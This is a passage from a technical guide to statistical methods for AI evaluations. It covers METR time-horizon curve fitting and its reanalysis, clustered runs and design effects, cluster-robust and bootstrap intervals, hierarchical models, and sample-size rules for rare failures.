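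| Task length | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 80% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 33% | 25% |
| Four times the horizon | 20% | 6% |

The curves differ most on tasks much longer than the horizon, where evaluators of the strongest AI models have the least data. Holmes and Schmitt found moderate support for the exponential shape, with a median R² of 0.92 after they grouped problems into bins. This grouping inflates R² because averaging within bins removes the differences between individual problems.

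### The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) checks METR's equation against METR's results for 26 AI models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks in 79 families. It compares four versions of the equation, in which *α*ⱼ is the ability of AI model *j*.

| Version | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|
| Separate slopes, METR's published method | *α*ⱼ − *β*ⱼ log₂ *t* |
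| Shared slope | *α*ⱼ − *β* log₂ *t* |
| Shared spline | *α*ⱼ − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*) |
| Shared spline with random effects | *α*ⱼ − *β*[*f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect] |

Giving each of the 26 AI models its own slope requires 52 coefficients, while a shared slope requires 27. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy, which agrees with Barry's result, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline.

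Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line in log time with a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never implies that longer tasks are easier. Thomas Kwa had considered a spline for METR's estimates, but explained in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a METR research note (2026), that there were too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra coefficients, and that METR wanted a method that was easy to understand and quick to run. Barry tried splines, but fitted one to each AI model separately, and they didn't beat the shared-slope version. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all 26 AI models together, so every model's results helped determine its shape.

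The fourth version adds a random effect for each task family and each task. Two tasks of equal length can then differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family can be unusually hard or easy together. METR's method handles families with a rule of thumb that gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*.

This version also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs of an AI model on the same task. The baseline treats these runs as independent and would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs are unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. Nguyen and Fithian therefore used a beta-binomial distribution. Each pairing of an AI model with a task gets its own probability of success, drawn at random from around the predicted value. All runs of a pairing share that probability, so ten runs of one pairing provide less evidence than ten runs of different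 pairings.

### Scores on held-out families

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out once. Splitting individual tasks at random would have made prediction too easy, because tasks in a family can be very similar. Every fit used results from all 26 AI models, so the test measures how well the versions predict results on new kinds of task, but not for new AI models.

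The 12 measures combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. The scores were the log score, the Brier score and two that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. The weightings were equal weight per task, equal weight per task family and METR's compromise between the two. Both spline versions had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent successes, because all the measures use the same predictions on the same runs. There was not enough data to establish an improvement for most individual AI models, so the evidence comes mainly from combining them.

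A Murphy diagram shows which decisions benefit from the better predictions. For example, a manager might give a task to an AI model only if the predicted chance of success is above a threshold *q*. Each failed attempt carries a penalty of *q*, and each withheld task that the model would have completed carries a penalty of 1 − *q*. With a threshold of 80%, these penalties are 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. The diagram plots the average penalty at every threshold from 0 to 1.

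Twice the area under this line is the Brier score. If one set of predictions has a lower line at every threshold, it is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. If the lines cross, the better choice depends on the threshold. The line's height at 50% also directly tests the time horizon, because the predicted chance of success exceeds 50% exactly when the task is shorter than the 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's versions had lower lines than the baseline at nearly all thresholds above about 40%, so their advantage is clearest for users who need a reasonable chance of success before they delegate a task.

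### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

The spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat section, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI models. Part of the reason may be that people spent much of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that these activities often took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

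Because of the flat region, equal tenfold increases in the horizon can require different improvements in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 2 between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks. An AI model with a 3-minute horizon would complete 38% of 30-minute tasks and would need an improvement of 0.5 in log-odds to raise its horizon tenfold. An AI model with a 30-minute horizon would complete only 12% of 5-hour tasks and would need four times as large an improvement. The two increases look the same size on METR's chart because its scale is logarithmic.

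Horizons in the flat region are also hard to estimate, because a small change in ability changes them a lot. The reanalysis changed the estimates most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new values fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the baseline and spline versions gave nearly identical curves. The reanalysis therefore gives little reason to revise the horizons of recent AI models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

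They also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match their own ability estimates almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) and match their new horizon estimates less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task an AI model can complete. If so, the steady upward trend is still informative, but the chart's time labels are less reliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

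### Errors in human time

Even the best curve depends on human task times, which are rough. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates lie within a factor of four. Errors in these times usually flatten the fitted slope, which lowers the 80% horizon. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models. Barry's tentative correction would reduce these 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction. Kwa and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. They averaged only successful human attempts, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

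The problem is worst for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take at least eight hours. The change of tasks also lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. Both Kwa and Barry have stressed how uncertain the estimates are, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of equation. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection of tasks.

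The human time for a task also depends on who does it. On a few real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a newcomer than by an expert colleague.

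### One ability or several

All these equations give each AI model a single ability. If that is correct, any AI model that is better than another on one kind of task should be better on every kind, apart from chance. Nguyen and Fithian list this among the conditions for a meaningful time horizon, but they assume it without testing it.

Kwa and colleagues found that AI models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. They also scored tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or limited resources. AI models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

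However, the AI models in these data come from several years of rapid progress. Newer ones are better at almost everything, so two separate skills would rise together and could look like one. A stricter test would compare AI models of similar overall ability, or check whether adding a second ability to the statistical model improves predictions on held-out tasks.

Some common objections to a single ability are objections to measuring difficulty by human time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI models struggle with some simple spatial problems but quickly finish other work that would take people extremely long. Kwa reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If visual tasks are equally hard for all AI models, a single ability can still describe the results, as long as the statistical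 model assigns those tasks higher difficulties than their human times suggest. A single ability fails only if AI models rank differently on different kinds of task.

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7, when the publicly available tasks are removed, while those of most other AI models change by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks, and it also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. Barry treats the result as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter. A separate skill at optimisation would also produce this result, and there are too few optimisation tasks to decide between the two explanations.

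METR's newer tasks may provide a better test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI models more easily on work that a computer can check, so coding may improve faster than judgement. If so, a single ability estimated mostly from coding tasks will overestimate how much a new AI model has improved at judgement. An analyst could estimate a separate ability for each AI model in each area, but would need enough tasks in every area.

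## Repeated runs, shared tasks and the effective sample size

Extra runs add less information if they repeat an AI model or task already in the data, because runs that share an AI model, task or task family tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians call such a group of runs a cluster. Treating clustered runs as independent usually makes standard errors too small and confidence intervals too narrow.

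### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation between two runs from the same cluster. It is 0 if the clusters make no difference and 1 if every run in a cluster has the same outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with an overall rate of *p*,

*ρ* = variance of the clusters' event rates / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In the invented data, six AI models each fail 25% of their runs and 24 never fail. The variance of these rates around the 5% average is 0.01, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475, so *ρ* is about 0.21. A random run has a 5% chance of failing, but the chance is 25% if another run of the same AI model failed.

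The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With *m* runs in each cluster, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 40 runs per AI model, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.21, or about 9.2. The 1,200 runs therefore carry about as much information on the overall failure rate as 1,200/9.2 = 130 independent runs. The 95% confidence interval widens from 3.8%–6.2% to about 1.3%–8.7%. (The value of 0.21 is slightly too high, because it counts chance variation in each AI model's observed rate as real. The usual correction gives 0.20 and an effective sample size of 139.)

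The formula also shows how to spend a budget. The table assumes that *ρ* stays at 0.21.

| AI models | Runs per AI model | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 104 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 130 |
| 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 141 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 240 |

The effective sample size for 30 AI models could not exceed 143, however many runs were added. Repeated answers to the same question have a similar limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

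Real benchmarks can have large design effects. MGSM, a mathematics test, has the same 250 questions in each of ten languages, and an AI model that solves a question in French will often solve it in German. Miller found that accounting for this correlation made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a *ρ* of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same kind of adjustment made the standard error three times as large.

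### Cluster-robust standard errors

The simplest remedy leaves the estimate alone and corrects its standard error. For an average over *n* runs, the cluster-robust standard error is

SE = (1/*n*) × √[Σ (sum of *y* − *ȳ* over the runs in a cluster)²]

The sum inside the square root is over clusters. If runs in the same cluster tend to fall above or below the average together, their deviations add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. Software usually applies a small correction for the number of clusters.

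The table compares standard errors for three quantities in the invented data. It assumes that the six failing AI models fail 8, 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5 of their 20 runs without the oversight notice and 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 with it. The last row uses the earlier example in which five of the six share a model feature, such as open weights, with ten AI models that never fail.

| Quantity (invented data) | Estimate | SE if runs were independent | Cluster-robust SE | Ratio of variances |
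|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 5.0% | 0.63 points | 1.86 points | 8.7 |
| Effect of removing the notice | 3.3 points | 1.25 points | 1.54 points | 1.5 |
| Difference between the two groups of 15 AI models | 6.7 points | 1.24 points | 3.56 points | 8.2 |

The design effect of about 9 doesn't apply to every estimate from the data set. Each AI model has runs with and without the notice, so its general tendency to fail cancels out of the comparison. Some extra uncertainty remains because the notice makes a large difference to a few AI models and none to most. Clustering affects the odds ratio of 2.07 for the notice even less. Its 95% interval was 1.2 to 3.6 when calculated earlier as if the runs were independent. A cluster-robust interval is almost the same if it corrects for the small number of AI models, six, that contribute to the estimate.

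Giving each AI model its own intercept removes differences in base rate, but not all the dependence within clusters. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) show that some correlation remains whenever runs in a cluster respond differently to something they share. They also advise against clustering at a finer level than the one at which a feature varies. A developer's safety policy varies by developer, so 30 AI models from five developers would give only five clusters.

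### When there are too few clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. It warns that with panels of 11 to 20 AI models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Thirty AI models may also be too few for a cluster-robust test if the events are concentrated in a handful of them. For the two groups of 15 in the table, the test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, while the earlier calculation from random splits of the AI models gives 0.17. The cluster-robust test therefore still exaggerates the evidence, though far less than counting rows, which gives a *p*-value of one in a million.

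Economists have two main alternatives. A cluster jackknife refits the regression with each cluster left out in turn and calculates the standard error from how much the estimate changes. A wild cluster bootstrap assumes the feature has no effect and creates artificial data sets by randomly flipping the signs of the residuals, with all the residuals in a cluster flipped together. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) simulated before-and-after comparisons of treated and untreated groups and found that the jackknife was always much better than standard methods, but still produced too many false positives when few clusters received the treatment. The evidence for both methods comes mainly from linear regression, so it is a weaker guide to logistic regression with rare failures.

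The jackknife can also show that an estimate depends on a single cluster. In the example with 15 AI models on each side, one group has only one failing AI model. If that model is left out, the group has no failures and the odds ratio is infinite. MacKinnon and colleagues advise that if an estimate can't be computed without one particular cluster, the original estimate probably shouldn't be believed.

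### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For clustered data, the analyst

1. draws clusters at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data, and keeps all the runs of each one
2. recalculates the estimate on the resampled data
3. repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This works for almost any estimate, including AUROC or a ranking. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) resampled its 40 scenarios and kept the two versions of each scenario together. To compare two AI models, it used the same scenarios for both in every resample and calculated the difference. Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B seemed hard to separate from their individual intervals, but the interval for their difference was well away from zero. The individual intervals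 include uncertainty about how hard the scenarios are, and much of this cancels when both models are tested on the same ones.

Resampling clusters can widen the intervals without changing the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research ideas written by different AI models, using 1,200 pairs of ideas in 200 groups. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but didn't change the most common ranking.

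The bootstrap also works poorly with few clusters or rare events. Among the 30 invented AI models, one group of 15 has only one model that fails. About 36% of resamples leave that model out, so they show no failures in its group. If no AI model in the data had failed, every resample would give a failure rate of zero and the interval would have no width. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of reasoning effort, gives raw counts alongside its bootstrap intervals for this reason.

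### Grouping by AI model and by task

Most evaluations run many AI models on the same tasks, so each run belongs to two overlapping clusters, one of runs by the same model and one of runs on the same task. Runs within either cluster can have similar results. Resampling only one kind of cluster leaves out the uncertainty from the other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own bootstrap, which resamples 53 runners but not the questions they share.

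Two-way clustering adds the two sources of variance and subtracts the part they have in common:

variance = variance clustered by AI model + variance clustered by task − variance clustered by pairing

As a separate example, suppose that 20 AI models each attempt 50 tasks ten times and succeed in half of the 10,000 runs. Success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between AI models and 30 points between tasks. The standard error of the average success rate is 0.5 points if the analyst treats the runs as independent, about 3.4 points with clustering by AI model, 4.2 points with clustering by task and 5.3 points with clustering by both.

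The right choice of clusters depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. Clustering by task is enough for a claim about the average of these 20 AI models on similar tasks. A claim about future AI models on the same tasks needs clustering by AI model, and a claim about new AI models on new tasks needs both. The main invented data set has only one task, so no method can use it to estimate how the failure rate varies between tasks.

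Two-way clustering can change which findings are supported. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), AI models answered up to 116 survey questions in the role of each of 2,700 invented people. With clustering by question and by person, the large effect of a person's ideology remained clear, but several small effects of race and age did not.

### Random effects and two different odds ratios

Instead of correcting the standard error afterwards, an analyst can include the clusters in the equation. A random-effects regression gives each AI model *j* its own adjustment to the log-odds, drawn from a normal distribution:

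log-odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *u*ⱼ,  *u*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, *τ*²)

Runs of the same AI model share the random intercept *u*ⱼ, which accounts for their correlation. The analyst estimates only the spread *τ* of these intercepts rather than 30 separate values, so the regression can also include model features such as release date. When runs are grouped by both model and task, a second random effect accounts for the correlation between runs on the same task.

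*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that random effects and cluster-robust standard errors account for the same correlation if it is equally strong in every cluster. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, a single *τ* is only an approximation, while the cluster-robust formula doesn't assume equal correlation. The normal distribution can also be a poor fit, as with the invented AI models, which fall into two groups with nothing between them.

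Random effects also change what the coefficient means. The odds ratio of 2.07 for all 30 AI models is a population-average odds ratio, and cluster-robust standard errors don't change it. A random-effects regression estimates a conditional odds ratio, which describes the change in odds for an AI model with a given tendency to fail. Within the six AI models that fail, the conditional odds ratio is 2.5 (odds of 40/80 against 20/100).

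The conditional odds ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the notice would affect one failure-prone AI model. The population-average odds ratio describes a collection of AI models like the 30 in the data, which is closer to what a regulator or a company that uses many models would need. But it depends on the share of models that are failure-prone. If that share were a half instead of a fifth, the population-average odds ratio would be 2.2, even though the notice would affect each model exactly as before.

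If the adjustments do follow a normal distribution, the conditional log-odds coefficient is larger than the population-average one by a factor of roughly √(1 + 0.35*τ*²). With *τ* = 2, a conditional odds ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a population-average odds ratio of about 1.8. Two studies could therefore report quite different odds ratios for the same effect if only one of them used random effects. For the 24 AI models that never fail, the 2.5 is an assumption, since their runs provide no evidence on how the notice affects their odds.

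### Partial pooling

Random effects also improve estimates for individual AI models with few runs. An analyst could use each AI model's own rate, which is noisy, or give all of them the overall rate, which ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that depends on the number of runs. A simple version is

estimate = (*n* × own rate + *k* × overall rate)/(*n* + *k*),  where *k* = (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*

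With *ρ* = 0.21, *k* is 3.75, so the overall rate counts as much as 3.75 extra runs. An AI model that fails two of four runs gets an estimated failure rate of 28% instead of 50%, while one that fails 20 of 40 gets 46%. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the average.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but in a safety test it will make an AI model that is much more dangerous than the others look safer than it is until it has enough runs. Partial pooling treats AI models as interchangeable draws from one population, which is hard to defend if one of them had unusual training. Adding a feature for that training would pull the model's estimate towards those of similar models instead of the overall average.

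A Bayesian hierarchical model extends partial pooling to several levels, such as runs within questions, questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within subjects. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses three levels to separate an agent's inconsistency on one task from differences between tasks. A Bayesian model also needs a prior distribution for each unknown, and these priors can keep estimates finite when a group has no failures.

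### HiBayES

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, fits statistical models of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate it on three sets of results.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two subjects, at about 66%. Using the midpoint is sensible if the subjects matter equally, but it doesn't require a hierarchical model, because averaging the two percentages gives the same figure.

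Luettgau and colleagues also report that conventional standard errors were much narrower than HiBayES's intervals and could cause overconfidence. For the separate subjects, the difference in width is mostly because they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, and the HiBayES interval runs from 44% to 49%. Partial pooling has little effect here because each subject has over a thousand questions.

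The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Both conventional tests and HiBayES showed that GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and BoolQ, a reading benchmark. The HiBayES intervals also showed a larger gap on DS-1000 (47%–53% for GPT-4o against 34%–40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) than on BoolQ (80%–83% against 75%–78%).

HiBayES's rule for interpreting intervals is less convincing. It treats two AI models as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. With little data, a wide interval can easily contain a narrow one even when the true rates are far apart. A better test of equivalence would be whether the interval for the difference between the rates lies within a range of differences too small to matter.

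The third example is the most relevant to agents. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, ten times each. Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, did so at up to four levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks an AI model either always passed or always failed, so the repeats among the 11,650 runs added little information. A beta-binomial statistical model, which allows for this pattern, fitted better than an ordinary binomial one. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but had no clear effect on hard ones.

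Luettgau and colleagues cite the better fit of their full statistical model as formal evidence that reasoning effort matters. However, the model they compared it with left out reasoning effort and was also an ordinary binomial model, unlike the full one, so the better fit can't be attributed to reasoning effort alone. The estimated effects for o1 and o3-mini are more direct evidence, but only these two AI models were tested at several levels of effort, which gives little basis for estimating how much effort would help a third.

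### The 2026 comparison of methods

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compared four methods on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a cluster bootstrap, and Bayesian hierarchical models fitted with HiBayES.

The two methods that ignore clusters gave biased performance estimates and could show false differences between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the clusters, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical statistical models were less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

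This is good evidence for partial pooling when agent runs are expensive, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. Priors and shrinkage limit how much estimates vary when data are scarce, and a method that always estimated an effect of zero would be perfectly stable. The advantage is convincing only if estimates from small samples are also close to those from large ones. With very few AI models, the prior largely determines the estimated spread between them, so an analyst should check whether a different reasonable prior changes the result.

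Other recent work also suggests that ignoring the structure of the data mainly harms estimates of uncertainty. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found that a beta-binomial statistical model left the rankings of agents almost unchanged on a mathematics test and a tool-use benchmark, but that standard methods substantially underestimated uncertainty. This underestimate matters most when two agents have similar scores.

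All these remedies require the analyst to know which runs belong together. Sets of jailbreak prompts often contain many near-copies that aren't labelled as such. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to the groups. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this method reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

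## Small samples and rare failures

A large table of results can contain little information because the results are clustered or because failures are rare. A table of 1,200 runs with only 60 failures provides much less evidence about what causes failure than its size suggests. With no failures, some of the usual formulas stop working.

### Events per variable

The standard error of a log-odds coefficient shows why events matter more than rows. For one yes-or-no feature and independent runs, the squared standard error is

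1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*

*a* and *b* are the numbers of failures in the two conditions, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of non-failures. The smallest counts contribute most to the sum. For the oversight notice in the invented data, the sum is 1/40 + 1/20 + 1/560 + 1/580 = 0.0785, and the two failure counts contribute 0.075 of it. The standard error is therefore 0.280. If failures were ten times rarer, the evaluator would need 12,000 runs to see the same 40 and 20 failures, and the standard error would still be 0.274.

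Statisticians therefore compare the number of events with the number of estimated parameters. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines events per variable (EPV) as the smaller of the number of events and the number of non-events, divided by the number of estimated parameters. On a capability test that AI models nearly always pass, EPV depends on the number of failures, even if the evaluator codes success as the event. Parameters can outnumber features, as the guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes. For example, a feature that records the AI model's developer in five categories uses four parameters.

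It is easy to count all rows by mistake instead of only those with the rarer outcome. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* reports a study that was planned with ten patients per variable and recruited 115. Only 18 patients had the outcome, which left three events for each of the six variables in the regression. The paper acknowledges the error and presents the regression as exploratory.

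### The ten-event rule and its critics

The most common rule is to have at least ten events per variable, which would allow six coefficients for the 60 failures in the invented example. The rule comes from a 1996 simulation study by Peduzzi and colleagues, who found no major problems above ten. In later simulations, Vittinghoff and McCulloch found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, but Courvoisier and colleagues found substantial problems even above ten.

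To find out why earlier studies disagreed, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each. Maximum likelihood exaggerated the coefficients in small samples. In one group of scenarios, the average exaggeration was 8.4% with 6 to 10 events per variable and 2.9% with 20 to 30. The exaggeration also depended on the size of the true effect, the number of features and the number of non-events, which the earlier studies had varied differently. Those studies had also mishandled data sets in which a feature predicted the outcome perfectly, often by discarding them. Such data sets have the strongest apparent effects, so discarding them makes the exaggeration look smaller than it is.

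Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, also reject a simple link between events per variable and adequate sample size. They tested the events-per-variable rule on over two million patient records, using yes-or-no features that few patients had. A scaffold used in only a few runs poses the same difficulty, because its coefficient depends on the failures in those runs, not on the total number of failures.

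### The criteria of Riley and colleagues

The ten-event rule is about the accuracy of coefficients. For prediction, the medical statistician Richard Riley and colleagues proposed calculating a minimum sample size for each of three criteria and using the largest:

1. The coefficients should need little shrinkage. The usual target is a factor of 0.9, which means an expected calibration slope of about 0.9 on new data.
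2. The statistical model's apparent fit, measured by a rescaled R², should exceed its corrected fit by no more than 0.05.
3. The estimate of the overall event rate should be accurate to within about five percentage points.

The sample size for the first criterion is

*n* = *P*/[(*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)]

*P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the target shrinkage factor. *R*² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of fit equal to 1 − e^(−2*G*/*n*), where *G* is the gain in log-likelihood over an equation with no features. The analyst has to guess *R*² in advance, usually from earlier studies. With 10 parameters, a target of 0.9 and an *R*² of 0.1, the formula gives 10/(0.1 × 0.1178), or about 849 independent observations.

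There will be about four failures per parameter if 5% of those observations are failures, and about 42 if half are, so no single number of events per variable can match both cases. The assumed R² also has to be interpreted differently in each case, because its maximum is about 0.33 when 5% of runs fail and 0.75 when half do.

Weak features need far more data. In the invented data, the notice on its own has an R² of 0.006. At that value, the formula requires about 1,500 runs for a single coefficient, while the ten-event rule requires ten failures, or about 200 runs.

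The three criteria can also be confusing when researchers report only the final sample size. *Nomogram for predicting postoperative recurrence in patients with microvascular invasion-negative hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that the method required 369 patients for five predictors at an event rate of 60%, and describes this as 44 events per predictor. But the third criterion alone requires 369 patients at that event rate, regardless of the number of predictors. This criterion also needs adjusting for rare failures. At a failure rate of 5%, estimating the rate to within five percentage points takes only 73 independent runs, but estimating it to within one point takes about 1,800.

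The invented data set has 1,200 rows, more than 849, but it covers only 30 AI models, so a model feature has only 30 distinct cases. With an R² of 0.1, the first criterion requires about 85 AI models for each model feature. Only six of the 30 models ever fail, so even the ten-event rule would not allow one coefficient for a model feature.

### Zero failures in 40 runs

In the invented data, each of 24 AI models passed all 40 of its runs, but this doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^40. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 7.2%, so the one-sided upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 7%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure,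 and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound applies to the mix of setups in the test. Each AI model had only 10 runs in any one setup, and with no failures in 10 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

The usual confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent runs is approximately normal. But the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate, so it is zero when no run fails. The interval then has no width, even though 40 runs without a failure don't prove that the AI model never fails. The table compares this interval with three alternatives.

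| Failures in 40 runs | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 2 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% | 1.5% to 16.5% |
| 10 | 11.6% to 38.4% | 14.2% to 40.2% | 12.7% to 41.2% | 14.2% to 40.3% |

The upper limits for zero failures are above 7.2% because these intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

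The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. It therefore still has width when no failures are observed. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its lower limit is slightly above zero even with no observed failures, because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the resulting distribution. This is not evidence that the AI model sometimes fails.

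*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single AI model, and Bayesian intervals for comparing two. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

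The case against the normal approximation is convincing, but the main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, as the uniform prior assumes. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Still, an average over such a wide range of rates is limited evidence about failures that occur 1% of the time. For a claim that a failure rate is below some limit, Clopper–Pearson is sensible because it errs on the cautious side.

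### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

The absence of failures is even weaker evidence when each prompt has only a few samples. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four AI models about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. With three samples per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. A small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and some failed all three times.

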